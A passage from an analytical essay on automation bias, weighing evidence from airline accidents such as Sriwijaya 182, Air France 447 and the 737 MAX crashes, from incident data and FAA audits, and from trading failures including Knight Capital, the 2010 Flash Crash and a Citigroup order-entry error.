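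The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", according to AOPA. Their lack of understanding made the over-reliance harder to prevent than simple neglect, because looking at the mode display more often would not have helped a pilot who thought HOLD was harmless. Some pilots in the Boeing 747 eye-tracking study had a similar problem. Checking the airspeed would have helped, since a pilot can see that 120 knots is too slow without understanding the autothrottle.

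### Sriwijaya Air 182: an autopilot that hid the problem

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) found that the autothrottle had pulled back the left thrust lever but not the right. The left lever moved back to as low as 34%, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022), while the right stayed at its climb setting of about 92%.

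The thrust levers began to separate as the aircraft climbed through 8,100 feet in a right turn. The stronger right engine was pushing the nose to the left and then banking the aircraft left, and the autopilot resisted by turning the control wheel to the right. As FlightGlobal explains, the wheel should have returned to neutral once the turn began, but it stayed deflected to the right. When the autopilot disconnected at about 10,700 feet, the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left and dived. An airliner typically takes about a minute to climb those 2,600 feet, so the pilots had roughly that long to notice the problem.

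This is the kind of camouflage that Bainbridge described. The crew had to notice the problem from the engine instruments, the roll angle, or the positions of the levers and control wheel. KNKT concluded that the crew had not monitored these closely. The right turn made the fault harder to spot, because a control wheel turned to the right looks normal in a right turn.

KNKT wrote that confirmation bias and complacency about the automation "may have led to reduced monitoring" by this crew, according to AviationPros' *Pilot Complacency Partly To Blame for 2021 Indonesia Jet Crash* (2022). The confirmation bias was the pilots' belief that the aircraft was turning right, as they had commanded, when it was rolling left.

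The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash* reports that the cockpit recorder did not capture the captain's voice, so there is little evidence about the crew. Investigators mostly had to infer how closely the pilots were monitoring from their failure to correct the thrust, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel warned about. KNKT could show that several signs were available, but it had no independent measure of how often the pilots looked at them. The accident is therefore better evidence of how an autopilot can hide a fault than of complacency.

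The autothrottle was also unreliable. AIN's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that maintenance logs recorded 65 unresolved problems with the autothrottle since 2013. If the pilots knew this history, they had good reason to watch the thrust levers, but otherwise they could have trusted this autothrottle as they did any other.

Other defenses failed too. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* describes a monitor on the aircraft that should have disengaged the autothrottle when the thrust became uneven, but did not do so in time. KNKT found that Sriwijaya had not adequately trained its pilots to recover from an unexpected roll. They might have lost control even if they had noticed the roll as it began.

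### Air France 447: an open disconnection

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode with less protection against stalling.

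The pilots in the cockpit noticed this failure, and the one flying announced that he had control, according to FlightGlobal. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned about 90 seconds after the emergency began, but none of the three pilots recognized the stall, and they never recovered from it. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the trouble started, killing all 228 people on board.

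The French investigation authority, the BEA, presented its findings on Air France Flight 447 in its *Final Report* (2012). The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and control inputs then destabilized the aircraft. The crew then failed to connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for that procedure, and neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The BEA wrote that the crew eventually suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation" (quoted in *Flying*).

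The pilots of Air France 447 knew within moments that the autopilot had disconnected, so this was not simply a case of complacency. They then failed to work out what had happened, which was also a weak point for the pilots in Casner's simulator study. Unlike those pilots, they also mishandled the aircraft.

In this accident, the crew may also have trusted automation too little. The aircraft correctly warned them that it was stalling, but according to AeroSafety World (2012), a magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots may have thought the warnings were false or taken the shaking of the stall for a sign that they were flying too fast. Their speed readings had just failed, so it was understandable to doubt the stall warnings.

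Automation may still have contributed over the longer term. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so pilots get almost no practice flying by hand at 35,000 feet, where the margin between too slow and too fast is small. Pilots can lack this practice even if they monitor the autopilot perfectly.

### The 737 MAX: warnings the crews could not resolve

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left and right sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees.

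KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives an almost second-by-second account of a crew that was watching the instruments and reporting what they showed. The captain's stick shaker went off as the nose lifted from the runway and continued for most of the flight. Within about ten seconds, the first officer told the captain that the two airspeed displays disagreed, and half a minute later he reported that the altitudes disagreed too. He also told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem.

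The captain asked for the emergency checklist for unreliable airspeed about a minute after takeoff, but the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find it and start reading. Meanwhile, the nose kept dropping, and the crew did not know why. KNKT lists 21 activations of MCAS over a little more than five minutes. Each time, the crew used the trim switches on the control column to bring the nose back up.

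Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had been busy with the radio and the checklist while the captain dealt with the trim. The first officer's initial correction lasted three seconds, and the next automatic nose-down movement lasted eight. Soon afterwards the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. By repeatedly correcting the nose, the captain may have hidden the size of the problem from the first officer, much as an autopilot would have.

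The investigators also criticized the assumptions behind the design. Boeing had followed American guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. KNKT's timings show that the crew took one to seven seconds to counter each activation, usually more than three. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes KNKT's conclusion that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond properly.

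KNKT did not hold Boeing solely responsible. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes nine contributing factors and says that Boeing set off the events, which would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. The crew's slow search for the checklist and the abrupt handover were weaknesses, but neither was a failure to notice a problem.

The second 737 MAX accident, Ethiopian Airlines 302, followed on 10 March 2019 and killed all 157 people on board. As in the first accident, false data from an angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, and the crew had warnings from shortly after takeoff. Unlike the Lion Air crew, they had instructions that Boeing and the FAA had issued after the first accident, and they switched off the electric trim as those instructions required. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the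 manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after takeoff.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The BEA also thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew didn't reduce thrust as the speed rose past the aircraft's limit, which gives some support to this criticism and could count as poor monitoring. But it is weak evidence that they trusted the automation too much, because they were dealing with a stick shaker, conflicting instruments and an aircraft that kept pitching down.

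### Sorting the accidents

The table sorts the accidents by the first important thing that went wrong between the crew and the automation.

| Type | Accident | What the crew could see | Who responded, and when | Main official findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure unnoticed | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Low airspeed for about half a minute | First officer, when the stick shaker went off at 460 feet | Altimeter fault; poor monitoring; incorrect stall recovery |
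| Failure unnoticed | Sriwijaya Air 182 | Uneven thrust levers for about a minute | No effective response before the aircraft rolled left | Autothrottle fault; poor monitoring; inadequate training |
| Wrong belief about the mode | Asiana 214 | HOLD for about a minute or more; low airspeed for roughly 35 seconds | Crew aware at about 200 feet; go-around below 100 feet | Mismanaged descent; unintended loss of speed control; poor monitoring; late go-around |
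| Failed takeover | Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnection at once, then stall warnings | Pilot flying, at once, but with the wrong inputs | Loss of control; stall never diagnosed |
| Design that defeated the crew | Lion Air 610 | Stick shaker and conflicting speeds from takeoff | First officer, within seconds | Wrong assumptions about pilots; single sensor; no guidance on MCAS |
| Design that defeated the crew | Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Stick shaker and conflicting instruments soon after takeoff | Both pilots, early in the flight | MCAS acting on false data; the NTSB and BEA also criticized the crew's performance |

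Most of these accidents would fit in more than one row. The Turkish crew was wrong about which altimeter the autothrottle used, and also failed to take over properly after the stall warning. Their accident could be classified as a failed takeover, since the Board thought a correct response to the warning would have saved the aircraft. The order of events still matters, because a crew that had noticed the low speed at 750 feet would have needed only to add thrust.

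Unnoticed failures and wrong beliefs are the hardest categories to tell apart, because beliefs affect what people look for. Asiana 214 was a case of wrong belief because the autothrottle worked as designed and the pilot misunderstood it. On Turkish 1951, the autothrottle acted on false data, and even a pilot who understood the system perfectly would have had no alert prompting a check. The remedies therefore differ. Better teaching about modes might have saved the Asiana flight, while the Turkish aircraft needed an autothrottle that compared its two altimeters.

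Two of the six accidents therefore began with an unnoticed failure, and in one of them investigators had little direct evidence of what the crew were doing. Asiana 214 supports the related claim that pilots who rely on automation can stop monitoring the quantity it controls, even when the automation has not failed.

### Hindsight, and the failures that crews caught

Investigators know how the flight ended, so the important signs stand out more to them than they did to the crew. Dekker warns against assuming that pilots noticed an indication just because the aircraft displayed it. On Turkish 1951, for example, some guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display, apparently because of the altimeter fault. Boeing's manuals gave pilots no reason to connect this with the autothrottle, although it looks like a valuable clue now.

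Allowing for hindsight does not excuse every missed sign, though. A fair test is whether pilots should have been checking something before anyone knew it would matter. Airspeed on final approach easily passes this test because every landing depends on it, but the missing guidance bars do not pass.

Hindsight can also make ordinary behavior look unusual. The NTSB criticized the Asiana crew for continuing an approach that was not stable at 500 feet, but it cited industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of such approaches to landing. Even if every crew that later crashed had continued, they would have been only about 3% more likely to do so than crews in general. Continuing was still a mistake, and a go-around would probably have prevented the accident, but the decision does not show that this crew was unusually careless.

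The parties to an investigation also have reputations and money at stake, so a manufacturer has an interest in blaming the pilots, while an airline or a pilots' union has an interest in blaming the design. The Dutch Safety Board's report includes nearly 80 pages of comments from the parties. Investigators are more independent, but official bodies can also weigh the same recordings differently, as they did in the dispute over Ethiopian 302.

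Investigators mainly see the failures that crews did not handle, which is the biggest limit of this evidence. Suppose an autothrottle wrongly idles the engines on 1,000 approaches, and crews catch it 999 times. Investigators would write a long report about the one miss, and its readers would learn nothing about the other 999 approaches. The six accidents here were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often crews miss failures or which type of accident is most common.

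Other crews appear to have landed two of these aircraft safely after similar problems. Albright notes that the autothrottle on the Turkish aircraft had entered the RETARD mode on two earlier flights, which landed safely. The night before the Lion Air accident, another crew flying the same aircraft to Jakarta got the same false sensor readings, switched off the electric trim and landed.

The crews coped on three of these five flights, but that ratio can't be used to estimate how often crews fail in general. Investigators looked into the three earlier flights because the same aircraft later crashed. If a crew catches a fault and mechanics then repair it, there may never be an accident report that mentions it.

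## Incident reports and observation of routine flights

Airlines and regulators have three main ways to learn about flights that ended safely. Pilots report their own mistakes and surprises, trained observers ride in cockpits, and airlines download the data their aircraft record. All three pick up failures that crews caught, but none gives an accurate count of them.

### How each source miscounts

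American pilots can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They can explain what they intended and what they thought the aircraft was doing, which no recorder stores. But the reports are a poor guide to how often monitoring fails, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report, and crews can't report problems they never noticed. Pilots also have more reason to report a wrong turn that a controller saw than an autothrottle fault they fixed in seconds, because the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

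In a Line Operations Safety Audit, observers ride on a random sample of an airline's normal flights and record the problems the crew met, the errors they made and what happened next. Researchers know how many flights were observed, so they can calculate rates, and the observers can record errors that the crew missed. But pilots probably monitor more carefully with someone sitting behind them. The audits also cover only airlines that request them, and those airlines may be more careful than the rest. Serious automation failures are too rare for this method to study well. If one occurred every 100,000 flights, observers on 9,000 flights would have about a 9% chance of seeing one.

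Airlines can also search their recorded flight data for events such as a speed below a set limit. This covers far more flights and does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. The search can overcount, because a gust may push the speed below the limit while the crew is watching closely, and it can miss problems that a pilot corrects early enough to leave no event. The recording shows when the thrust changed, but not when the pilot noticed that it needed to.

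### The 2013 review

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, combined several of these sources. The group, which included FAA officials, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 pilot reports, and compared them with audit data from 9,155 observed flights. It could not get broad access to recorded flight data or to the reports pilots make to their own airlines. Some airlines had become reluctant to share those reports after such reports were used in a lawsuit over an accident.

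The group chose only events that involved control of the flight path or speed, so its percentages do not describe accidents in general. It also required a final accident report by July 2009, which excludes all six famous accidents discussed earlier, so the review is separate evidence.

In over 60% of the accidents, pilots made manual-handling errors, such as recovering incorrectly from a stall or failing to take control after the autopilot disconnected. They were out of the loop in more than half and overconfident in the automation in about 27%. The figure for mode errors is less certain. According to the main text, pilots selected the wrong mode in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven, but according to an appendix, the reviewers identified only two.

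Failures to cross-check the other pilot's entries and actions occurred in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on observed flights. If the two shares are comparable, an accident was at least three times as likely on a flight with such a failure as on one without. The true difference is probably smaller, because investigators spend months looking for errors, while an observer has to spot them as they happen.

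In the pilots' own reports, by contrast, the reviewers found pilots out of the loop in only about 12% of cases, perhaps because pilots find this hard to recognize in themselves. Nearly 60% of the reports involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. Many of these came in a burst around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced new satellite-era departure routes. The total alone could therefore give the false impression that pilots everywhere were getting worse at navigation.

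### What crews caught on ordinary flights

The audit data include errors pilots made when using the automation, such as entering the wrong route. Crews caught and dealt with 52% of these before they led to anything else. Another 37% led to a further error or put the aircraft in an unwanted state, such as flying at the wrong speed. If none of the caught errors did so, about three-quarters of the uncaught ones did. Catching these errors requires much the same checking as catching the machine's. The 52% may be too high, because some errors will have escaped both the crew and the observer.

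Equipment malfunctions occurred on 20% of observed flights and were a factor in over half of the major incidents but only 15% of the accidents. The working group concluded that pilots manage malfunctions successfully as part of normal flying, but gave no figure for how often. Accidents are so rare that nearly all malfunctions must end harmlessly. This is weak evidence that pilots monitor well, because many malfunctions are minor or set off a warning, and most do not involve the automation that controls the flight path.

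Some incidents were serious, and the crews had no checklist for them. In 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let data from a sensor already known to be faulty reach the autopilot and flight computer. The aircraft's manuals did not tell the crew how to respond to the resulting upset, and the working group cites the flight as a case of pilots relying on their own knowledge and skill.

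On the observed flights, skipping or shortening a cross-check rarely affected the flight path. The working group concluded that the systems had become so reliable that pilots saw little benefit in laborious checks, especially when they were busy. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's theory that people learn to check less when nothing bad happens, and the evidence here comes from working airline crews rather than students.

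Observers rated monitoring and cross-checking as poor or marginal on 36% of flights with no recorded automation error, and on 62% of flights where a mismanaged error had consequences. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because the same observer saw the outcome and gave the rating, but it cannot explain the 36% on flights with no recorded error. Observers even described some crews' use of automation before takeoff as outstanding when the crews had done little more than follow procedures. The working group worried that pilots and observers had come to accept less than full compliance as normal.

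### What the FAA was measuring

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined how the FAA was dealing with pilots' reliance on automation. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. But according to AIN (2016), the agency had no process for assessing whether airline pilots monitored the automation adequately or kept up their manual flying skills.

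*FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (Avionics Today, 2016) reports that the auditors interviewed managers at nine airlines. These interviews cannot show how well pilots monitor, but the audit's more important finding was that the FAA could not show this either.

The inspector general made two recommendations, one on monitoring and one on manual flying, and called for new guidance and standards. The FAA has since acted on at least part of this advice. One of its advisory committees unanimously adopted ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*, which built on the 2013 review, and the FAA's 2022 guidance to airlines covers both monitoring and hand-flying. But guidance only covers what airlines should teach. To close the gap the auditors found, the FAA would also need to measure how well pilots monitor and how often they fly by hand.

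### Two Australian flights

Individual incidents can show details that percentages leave out, such as what a crew was doing while a problem developed. Aerossurance's *B737 Speed Decay, Automation and Distraction* (2015), which draws on findings by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 climbing out of Adelaide on autopilot on 7 November 2014. At about 25,000 feet, the crew selected a mode called level change, apparently to manage the climb through turbulence. They meant to return to the previous mode but forgot.

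At 26,500 feet the autopilot switched, as designed, from holding an airspeed of 280 knots to holding Mach 0.69, a fixed fraction of the speed of sound. Air gets thinner with height, so an aircraft's instruments show a falling airspeed as it climbs at a constant Mach number. By 39,000 feet the reading had fallen to 216 knots, the minimum speed for maneuvering. The captain then noticed, and the crew sped up and continued safely to Brisbane.

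A climb of 12,500 feet at those altitudes probably takes around ten minutes, so the crew had far longer to notice the falling speed than the pilots of Turkish 1951 or Asiana 214. As on the Asiana flight, the automation was working properly in a mode that did not do what the pilots needed. The crew later mentioned sun glare, radio calls, messages from the cabin, other traffic and breakfast, which they had eaten at separate times. Recorded data would have shown the loss of speed but not the glare or the breakfast. But pilots explaining a lapse to their employer have a reason to emphasize distractions.

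The Daily Beast's *Autopilot Steers Plane Towards Mountain as Pilots Distracted* summarizes the ATSB's account of an Alliance Airlines Embraer 190 that took off from Cairns at night in July 2025 with 94 people on board. The first officer turned left and engaged the autopilot, but the aircraft began turning right, towards high ground. The captain noticed and told the first officer to correct the turn.

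The autopilot was following a directive to turn right, so the cause may have been a wrong setting rather than a fault. The captain caught the turn, but neither pilot had noticed that the landing gear was still down. When the captain realized this, he raised the gear "reflexively", although the aircraft was 17 knots too fast to do so safely. He had already remarked on the slow climb, which was a clue because extended gear adds drag. The ATSB's Stuart Macleod said that the pilots' focus on the flight path delayed their noticing that it was down.

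### Private flying is a separate case

In November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American group concerned with flying outside the airlines, issued a briefing on reliance on autopilots. It deals with controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. The committee estimates that US general aviation has about 40 of these accidents in a typical year and that about half are fatal, AVweb reports. More than three-quarters of the accidents happen in daylight.

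The committee found that automation contributed to some of these accidents and warned, as Bainbridge had, that an autopilot can mask problems such as ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor. But the committee's figures do not separate accidents involving autopilots from the rest, and many of the accidents had other causes. In a study of 41 accidents, for example, 11 pilots had continued into cloud or poor visibility while flying by sight, and all 11 accidents were fatal.

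These numbers are weak evidence about airlines. Private pilots often fly alone, and many train and fly far less than airline pilots. Some of their autopilots cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, while airliners must carry terrain warning systems. The 2013 working group credits those systems and better approach procedures with greatly reducing the risk of such accidents in airline flying.

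### Why accidents can fall while monitoring gets worse

Airbus's accident statistics divide jet airliners into four generations. The first were the early jets of the 1950s, and the second had better autopilots. The third, from the early 1980s, added electronic displays and flight management systems. The fourth, from 1988, has computerized controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before, and in recent years the fourth generation's rate has been roughly half the third's. Airbus pioneered the fourth generation, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the long decline is not in dispute.

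Automation has helped make flying safer, but so have other improvements. The working group lists more reliable engines, better simulators, crew training, collision warnings and the sharing of safety data. An American safety program that began in 1998 reported that the fatality rate in the country's commercial aviation had fallen by 83% by 2007, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of autopilots from the effects of other changes.

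For accidents that begin with a missed automation failure, the rate has three parts:

**accidents per flight = failures per flight × share missed × chance that a missed failure causes an accident**

Suppose these accidents fell by half and the last part stayed the same. If failures also fell by half, crews are monitoring as well as before. If failures fell by three-quarters, crews are missing twice as large a share of them as before. The accident rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether monitoring has become worse. These accidents are also a small part of the total, so a fall in collisions with terrain could offset a rise in them.

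To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count the failures that did no harm.

| Measure | Safer automation, same monitoring | Safer automation, poorer monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million flights | Fall | Fall |
| Share of failures missed | Stays the same | Rises |
| Time before crews respond | Stays the same | Rises |
| Accidents from missed failures | Fall as fast as failures | Fall more slowly, or rise |

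Researchers would have to compare similar failures, since newer aircraft may fail in ways that are harder to notice. They could, for example, study cases where the autothrottle stops holding speed without a warning. Maintenance records and flight recorders could show how often this happens and how long the speed falls before a pilot acts. Researchers could then compare aircraft generations, or pilots with different amounts of experience on the same aircraft. They would still need eye tracking, or interviews soon after the flight, to tell whether a pilot had not noticed the problem or had noticed and was waiting.

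Airlines already hold much of the recorded data. An American program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing pools it and removes identifying details, but in 2013 the data was available mainly to the program's members.

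## Trading failures documented by regulators

Trading firms record every order they send, but outsiders see few of these records. The most detailed public accounts of trading failures come from regulators, who usually publish them when they punish a firm.

That purpose affects what the accounts contain. An accident investigator tries to explain why a crew acted as it did, whereas a financial regulator has to show that a firm broke a rule. Most of the relevant rules concern the firm's controls, not its employees' attention. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), for example, the main question was whether the broker had "reasonably designed" controls on its market access. The order details the missing checks but contains very little about what anyone at the firm was thinking.

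Firms also tend to settle. Knight accepted the SEC's findings without admitting or denying them. Citigroup's London trading company did not dispute two British regulators' findings, and settling cut each fine by 30%, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. No court tested either account. Like accident reports, enforcement orders leave out most failures that someone caught in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

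### Knight Capital: an old function starts up again

Knight, an American broker, handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its order routers, SMARS, received parent orders and split them into child orders. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

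The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the router's servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. Knight did not test Power Peg after this change, so it did not discover that the function would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

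Knight's programmers then reused a flag, or order marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent one child order after another. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second.

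Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading, though the loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed these positions.

### The 97 emails

Knight had a possible clue before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for the early session, and from about 8:01 these orders caused an internal system to send automatic emails to a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

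In a press release, the SEC (2013) described the 97 emails as an opportunity to find and fix the problem, but it also acknowledged that Knight had not designed them as alerts. Staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived. If the messages were nearly always harmless, that habit was close to what Moray and Inagaki would call sensible checking. Judging the habit would require knowing how many similar emails the staff received on an ordinary day, which the SEC did not report.

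The wording was not much help either. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so an employee who remembered it might have been reassured to read that it was disabled.

The emails are therefore weak evidence of automation bias. There is no evidence that the lack of an alarm reassured Knight's staff, who may not have opened the messages. Their failure to use the emails after 9:30 is harder to excuse, because they were urgently looking for a cause and the emails pointed to the right router and function.

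### Forty-five minutes with the router running

Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account" as the market opened. Knight used this account partly to hold, temporarily, trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account held positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

Their main monitoring screen made the job harder because it gave no automatic alerts and depended entirely on someone watching it. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but the screen did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

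By the end, the unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit within the first second, and an automatic stop set there would have acted before anyone could read the screen. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this router.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse because it allowed new orders to start Power Peg on those servers too, though undoing a change is a natural response when a system fails the same day. The SEC criticized Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC did not explain in its order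 how the staff finally stopped the router.

Like the crew of Air France 447, Knight's staff knew almost at once that something was wrong, failed to work out what it was, and made it worse by acting on a mistaken diagnosis. Unlike the pilots, they could have switched off the router and then taken time to think. They may have hesitated because the router normally carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and switching it off would have left customers' orders unfilled.

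The case for complacency is stronger in the months before the failure. Knight's compliance reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. This was poor risk management, and perhaps too much faith in reliable software, but it is different from a supervisor failing to notice that a machine has gone wrong.

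### 6 May 2010: a program that met its target

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated order ran as its user had instructed. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The commissions themselves took no position on the report's findings.

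*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's account at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing investments against a fall in share prices. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller could have traded the contracts as a single block, handed them to a futures broker or managed the sale manually.

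The company used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It had sold 75,000 contracts in a day once before, but that sale took more than five hours and was done by hand and with programs that took account of price and time.

A volume target is usually a sensible precaution because heavy trading tends to mean there are many buyers. This time, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who do not hold positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) describes how the high-frequency traders then began selling what they had bought, passing contracts back and forth like a "hot potato".

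Each of these trades added to the volume the algorithm was following. To use invented numbers, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no long-term investor has decided to buy more. The algorithm used volume to judge how much the market could absorb after volume had stopped being a measure of that.

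By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed the safeguard for cases where a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price down too far. During the pause, traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning.

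Prices stabilized and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level. But many individual shares and funds kept falling for a while, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Lo notes that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for a penny.

Human judgment probably did not stop the fall, because five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a market crash. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped by giving new buy orders time to arrive before the next sale. But this was a single event, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

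### Disputes over the cause

The market data firm Nanex disputed the algorithm's role, arguing that the large seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately, so the algorithm was waiting for buyers and not chasing the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by the economists Menkveld and Yueshen that contradicts this claim: half of the seller's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

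The timing of the sales raises a better objection. According to WatersTechnology, regulators said the algorithm sold the contracts within 20 minutes. If so, it sold about 40,000 of them in the six or seven minutes after the pause, roughly twice as fast as before, yet prices recovered. If the market could absorb faster selling a few minutes later, the algorithm cannot fully explain the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen suggested that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which could have kept buyers in one market from supporting prices in the other.

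Researchers also disagree about how much to blame high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders bought and sold in much the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, while the slower market makers changed their behavior. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. This research is not fully independent of the official account, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the agencies' staff drew on an early draft of the paper.

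In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a tactic called spoofing. He pleaded guilty the following year to wire fraud and spoofing. Prosecutors said his orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders waiting on the exchange that afternoon. But they also said this cycle of orders ended at 2:40, five minutes before the pause, so it may have weakened the market without triggering the final plunge. Lo treats Sarao's trading as a plausible part of the explanation.

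Prices fell for 13 minutes while the mutual fund company's algorithm ran, long enough for someone to notice and pause it. A trader who looked only at the algorithm's progress would have seen it selling on target, much like a pilot whose autopilot holds the aircraft level while a fault gets worse. But records of orders and prices cannot show whether automation bias played a part, because they don't record whether anyone was watching or took the algorithm's smooth running as a sign that all was well. The clearest mistake came earlier, when the company chose an algorithm with no price limit on a volatile day. That was an error in instructing the machine, however closely someone watched it afterwards.

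### Citigroup: 58 million in the wrong box

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool that could build the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order entry system directly. It had separate boxes for the order's value and the number of index units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

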